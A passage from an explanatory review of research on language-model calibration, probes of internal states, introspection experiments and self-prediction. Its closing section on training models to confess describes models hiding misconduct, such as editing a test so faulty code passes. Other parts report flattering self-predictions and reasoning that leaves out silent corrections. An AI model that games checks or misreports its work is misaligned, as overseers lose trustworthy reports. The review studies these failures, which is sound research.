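Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, is another suspected cause of poor calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that its token probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly worse afterwards. They attribute the good initial calibration to the way models first learn from text, which tends to scale a group of probabilities up or down if doing so would improve the predictions. Rewarding right answers does not push the model to make such corrections.

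In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Before training, the model was right 39.7% of the time and its stated confidence was very poor, with a calibration error of 0.53. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers, raised accuracy to 63.0% and lowered the error to 0.37, but a model with that accuracy would get the same error by stating 100% every time. The chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was 50%, which is no better than chance and also consistent with always stating 100%.

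On six unfamiliar sets of questions, ordinary reinforcement learning left accuracy almost unchanged but raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. Calibration was already poor before this training, so reinforcement learning can't have been the only cause of the error.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Damani and colleagues changed the reward to

1 if the answer is right (otherwise 0) − (stated confidence − 1 if right, 0 if wrong)².

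A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. As with the plain Brier score, the best confidence to state is the real probability p that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic score, a model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time receives an average penalty of about 0.69, which is larger than its average reward of 0.5 for correctness. The model would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

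The researchers trained one model on the paragraph questions and another on mathematics. The last column gives the average for other kinds of questions.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paragraph questions** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
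| **Mathematics** | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Reward with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy. Most of the benefit came from training, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty that the model learned to write. When the ordinary model was asked to write the same kind of analysis, its error on the paragraph questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The experiments used a single small model, so they don't show how well the method works on the most capable models.

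### A failed attempt to teach confidence

Another attempt to train stated confidence failed in April 2026. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, then tried to train it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

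Cacioli preregistered a plan to train a model only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false statements. After training, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 55.4% to 50.9%, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to state high confidence every time.

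In an unplanned run, Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. The ranking figure rose to 77.4%. A control model trained on the same confidence numbers, shuffled among the questions, stayed at 50.1%, so the improvement didn't come merely from practising the format. But the model now almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. The result comes from one small model and one training run, and nobody had predicted it.

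### The need for outside labels

The training targets count the model's correct answers, which requires an answer key, though Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own answers and not from an outside source of truth. Of the 2,000 questions, the model got 963 right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times. Agreement among the ten answers alone could not have separated the questions it always got right from those where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

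The reward with a Brier term and the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues also need an answer key. Rescaling a model's probabilities requires a sample of questions with known answers to find the right scale. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be consistent with themselves, often without any outside source of truth, but they make an exception for calibration because a model cannot compute for itself whether its answers are right. Asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty and counting agreement among its answers don't need an answer key, but reflection helped only a little in the experiment by Damani and colleagues, and agreement misses repeated errors. Once trained, a model can state its confidence without an answer key, but people still need one to check whether the stated confidence is accurate.

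### Unfamiliar questions

Calibration often fails to carry over to new kinds of questions, even when the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones does. After Damani and colleagues trained their model on the paragraph questions, it had a 69% chance of giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions the chance was 68%, but the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

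Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when they trained a model on trivia to predict which questions it could answer. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions it could answer above those it couldn't 93% of the time, yet its Brier score was 0.194. Training on a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, lowered the score to 0.042. The ranking can also be less accurate on a different kind of task. When the task was to guess the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model's ranking was right only 61% of the time, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The ranking accuracy of Cacioli's retrained model fell from 77% on trivia to 62% on a general knowledge exam.

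If a model still tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones on a new kind of question, a modest number of labelled questions of that kind is enough to work out how often answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Without that tendency, adjusting the numbers can correct the average confidence but can't show which answers to check.

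## Evidence on whether models can read their own states

When a model gives the wrong answer "James Monroe" with 95% confidence, either nothing inside the model distinguishes this answer from a correct one, or something does and the stated confidence doesn't reflect it. In the first case, the model needs new facts or an external check. In the second, a better way of reporting the information it already has might be enough.

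### What a probe can show

Researchers use linear probes to look for information in a model that it does not report. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, such as an estimate of whether an answer is right. Researchers fit the weights on answers they have marked as right or wrong, then test the probe on new answers.

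The model may not use the information that a probe finds. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's activations at some positions in the text predicted both whether an answer was right and how confident the model would say it was, but changing those activations did not affect the confidence it stated. A probe may also detect something simpler than correctness, such as the difficulty of the question.

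Probes often separate right answers from wrong ones better than a model's stated confidence does. Before Cacioli retrained the small Gemma model, its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 55.4% of the time, while a probe on its last layer did so 80.5% of the time. The last layer therefore held some information about correctness that the stated confidence did not reflect.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models, which often reach several provisional answers before settling on one. They used a probe, a very small network that often reduced to a linear one, to read the model's activations at the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained an answer. The table shows how often the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones in an 8-billion-parameter model.

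| Probe trained on | School arithmetic | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 82% | 80% | 69% | 56% |
| MATH | 83% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
| Logic questions | 77% | 74% | 81% | 67% |

On logic questions, the MATH probe scored only four points below a probe trained on them, which reached 67%, so poor transfer explains little of the low scores in the last column. Calibration transferred less well, as with stated confidence. The MATH probe's calibration error was 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME.

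Part of this signal appears before the model has written an answer, so it can't come from inspecting one. A tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning, a probe already predicted with about 65% accuracy whether the answer would be right, compared with 79% at best. The models also made poor use of the signal. Stopping them once the probe's score was high enough cut the text by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, so they had often kept working after reaching an answer that, based on their activations, was probably right.

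### Errors that models correct without comment

Changing a model's reasoning or activations and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than a probe. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and let it continue. On school arithmetic, three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters wrote a correction less than 6% of the time. In 55–78% of cases, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right. In one example, the reasoning concludes that the answer is $20, and the model then answers $18.

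Memorising the answers or solving the problem again from scratch does not seem to fully explain the silent corrections. They also occurred on newly written problems, and when the researchers hid the question so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from.

The researchers then compared the models' activations while they wrote final answers with and without a planted error, and called the average difference a critique vector. Adding this vector to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, raised its accuracy on arithmetic problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%. Subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also helped models find errors in solutions they were given to check, by about five percentage points on one test.

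The mechanism rarely corrected errors the models made themselves. On unaltered arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong result in its reasoning in 17.5% of runs. It still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those runs, or 1.9% of all runs. The other models recovered even less often. As in the blind-spot tests, a model usually has the knowledge to correct a planted error.

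Adding the critique vector brought only small gains on standard tests, at most two questions out of 30 on the AIME competitions. Qwen3-4B gained 5 points on school arithmetic, but this gain is hard to interpret because its baseline was 57.7%, while the same model scored about 96% on that test elsewhere in the paper.

A model's ability to check its own answers can depend on very few components. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. They found that turning off as few as three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, could disable self-verification. But a Countdown solution is easy to check because the question supplies the target.

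### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might compute it earlier and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with a prompt that has a line break between the answer and the request for a confidence rating. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so what the model computes at the line break cannot depend on the request.

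Adding an activation pattern typical of high-confidence answers at the line break raised the confidence the model later stated, and adding a low-confidence pattern lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. Stated confidence also fell when the researchers replaced the line-break activations of a confident answer with those from an unconfident answer to another question, even though the prompt was unchanged. When they stopped the model from drawing directly on the question and answer as it gave its rating, the rating changed no more than in a control test.

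The stored evaluation also contains information that the token probabilities don't. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had a model verify its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Given one error the model would reject and one it would accept, a probe of its activations at the line break ranked the two correctly 96% of the time. The best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities did so 72% of the time.

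This probe predicts the model's verdict, which may be wrong. When the model accepted an error, its activations usually already resembled those for an answer it would accept, so reporting this signal more faithfully would have exposed few of these errors. The activations contained a little more information about which errors the model could fix. Among wrong answers the model later changed, a probe ranked successful changes above unsuccessful ones 61% of the time, while stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance.

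Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that poorly calibrated confidence is a "readout failure". They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's scores correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct answers over repeated attempts. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations. The researchers then used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question and adjusted its activations to make it state a matching number. On MATH, this reduced calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

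These are large improvements, but the model doesn't read its own state in this set-up. The probe supplies the number, and the adjustment makes the model repeat it. Fitting the probe requires an answer key. The probe reads the activations before the model starts to answer, so it can identify questions on which the model tends to fail but can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same question.

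### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to whether it will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average gap of 16 percentage points in ranking accuracy.

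Such a gap could arise even if confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model gives its answer whenever its confidence is above some threshold, confidence will be a very good predictor of whether it answers, even if it is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. Kumaran tested this explanation in the four models without reasoning by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would give the answer (a median ranking accuracy of 64%), but not whether the answer was right (49%). Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer, so the remainder could have been evidence they missed, but then it should have predicted correctness too.

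Activations in Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. Immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, one probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with a ranking accuracy of 94%, but another reached only 66% when predicting whether the answer was correct. Reasoning models showed the same gap in stated confidence, although their token probabilities were not consistently better at identifying right answers.

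### Predicting their own behaviour

A model's self-knowledge could also include how it will behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with measurements from nine evaluations. One evaluation measures, for each exam subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model then estimates these rates, and the correlation between the estimated and measured rates shows whether it identifies the subjects where it gives way most often. The table shows average correlations over the evaluations.

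| Information in the prompt | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself gave no advantage over asking about AI agents in general. The last column makes the other models look somewhat better than they are, because averaging several answers cancels some of their random errors. In the fairer comparison, which uses single models' answers, a model that was given the exact questions produced answers that correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

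On some tests, little of the variation in results was specific to one model, since the same exam subjects were hard for all of them. But on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and models still predicted their own behavior poorly. Larger models were not detectably better at it. Asking a model about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made its answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

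Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) also found weak self-prediction in 15 models. The best model was right 63% of the time when asked whether it would list one word as an association with another. The researchers give 50% as the chance level, but most of the words offered were not on the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have scored more than 50%. When models ranked four questions by how hard they would find them, they ordered about 60–70% of pairs correctly, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The study did not test whether one model could predict another equally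 well, so even the correct predictions may reflect general knowledge.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did make that comparison and got a more favourable result. Their tasks include predicting a particular word of a reply and identifying which of five similar questions produced it. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so they couldn't write out the reply first. On average they predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

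In another task, GPT-5.2 predicted which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers give a similar explanation after examining another model's attention.

The two sets of results are compatible if a model can predict a single reply by starting to compute it. When a prompt asks for the third word of the model's reply to a question, the prompt includes that question, so the network that would produce the reply is already processing it. The model can't work out from one such computation how often it gives way to objections across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a similar explanation.

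### Planting a state and asking about it

The best evidence that models can sometimes report their internal states comes from experiments that plant a known state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, which planted the concept of capitalized text without changing the prompt, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

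In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and the other models tested did worse. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent other details about their experience.

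Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary self-evaluation. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When they also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

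Detecting a planted concept and naming it may need different abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the test on Gemma 3 27B and measures detection and naming separately. It points out that a model with the direction for "bread" added in a late layer should produce the word "bread" whether or not it has detected the concept.

Another, simpler explanation for detection is that the model notices only that its state is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that in Lindsey's design, the trials with altered activations are also the trials in which the model's state is unusual. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported that their activations had been tampered with in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models seem to have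 detected that something was odd without identifying the cause. The Claude models might have done better, but Singh and colleagues could not test them because those models' activations are not public.

Researchers have re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models or better, so success on this task doesn't require access to internal states.

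Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately, and could not have guessed them from general knowledge about AI. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

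Even if a model can reliably detect planted states, that might not help it detect factual errors. A planted concept is out of place, which gives the model something to detect. A model that has wrongly learned that Monroe was the third president may recall this much as it recalls a true fact.

### Training models to confess

A model may also have the relevant information but be rewarded for leaving it out. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described confessions, a method meant to remove this incentive. After giving its answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that it often admitted misconduct that its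 answer had concealed. They also found that the training modestly improved the honesty of its reports.

Confessions are best suited to actions that leave a record. If a model changes a test so that its faulty program passes, the change is in the text it has just produced, and the model can report it without access to its activations. A second model could check the confession against the same record. However, if the grader that rewards confessions misses some kind of misconduct, training may reward reports that leave it out.

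A model that is unaware of its error will repeat it in an honest confession. If it believes Monroe was the third president, it will report that it answered correctly, and rewarding sincerity gives it no reason to change the report. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong trivia answers, which suggests that such cases can be common, at least in a model of that size. When the R1 models replaced a wrong result with the right one, they usually did not mention the correction. In those cases, a complete account of how they reached the answer would have to include a step that appears nowhere in their written reasoning.
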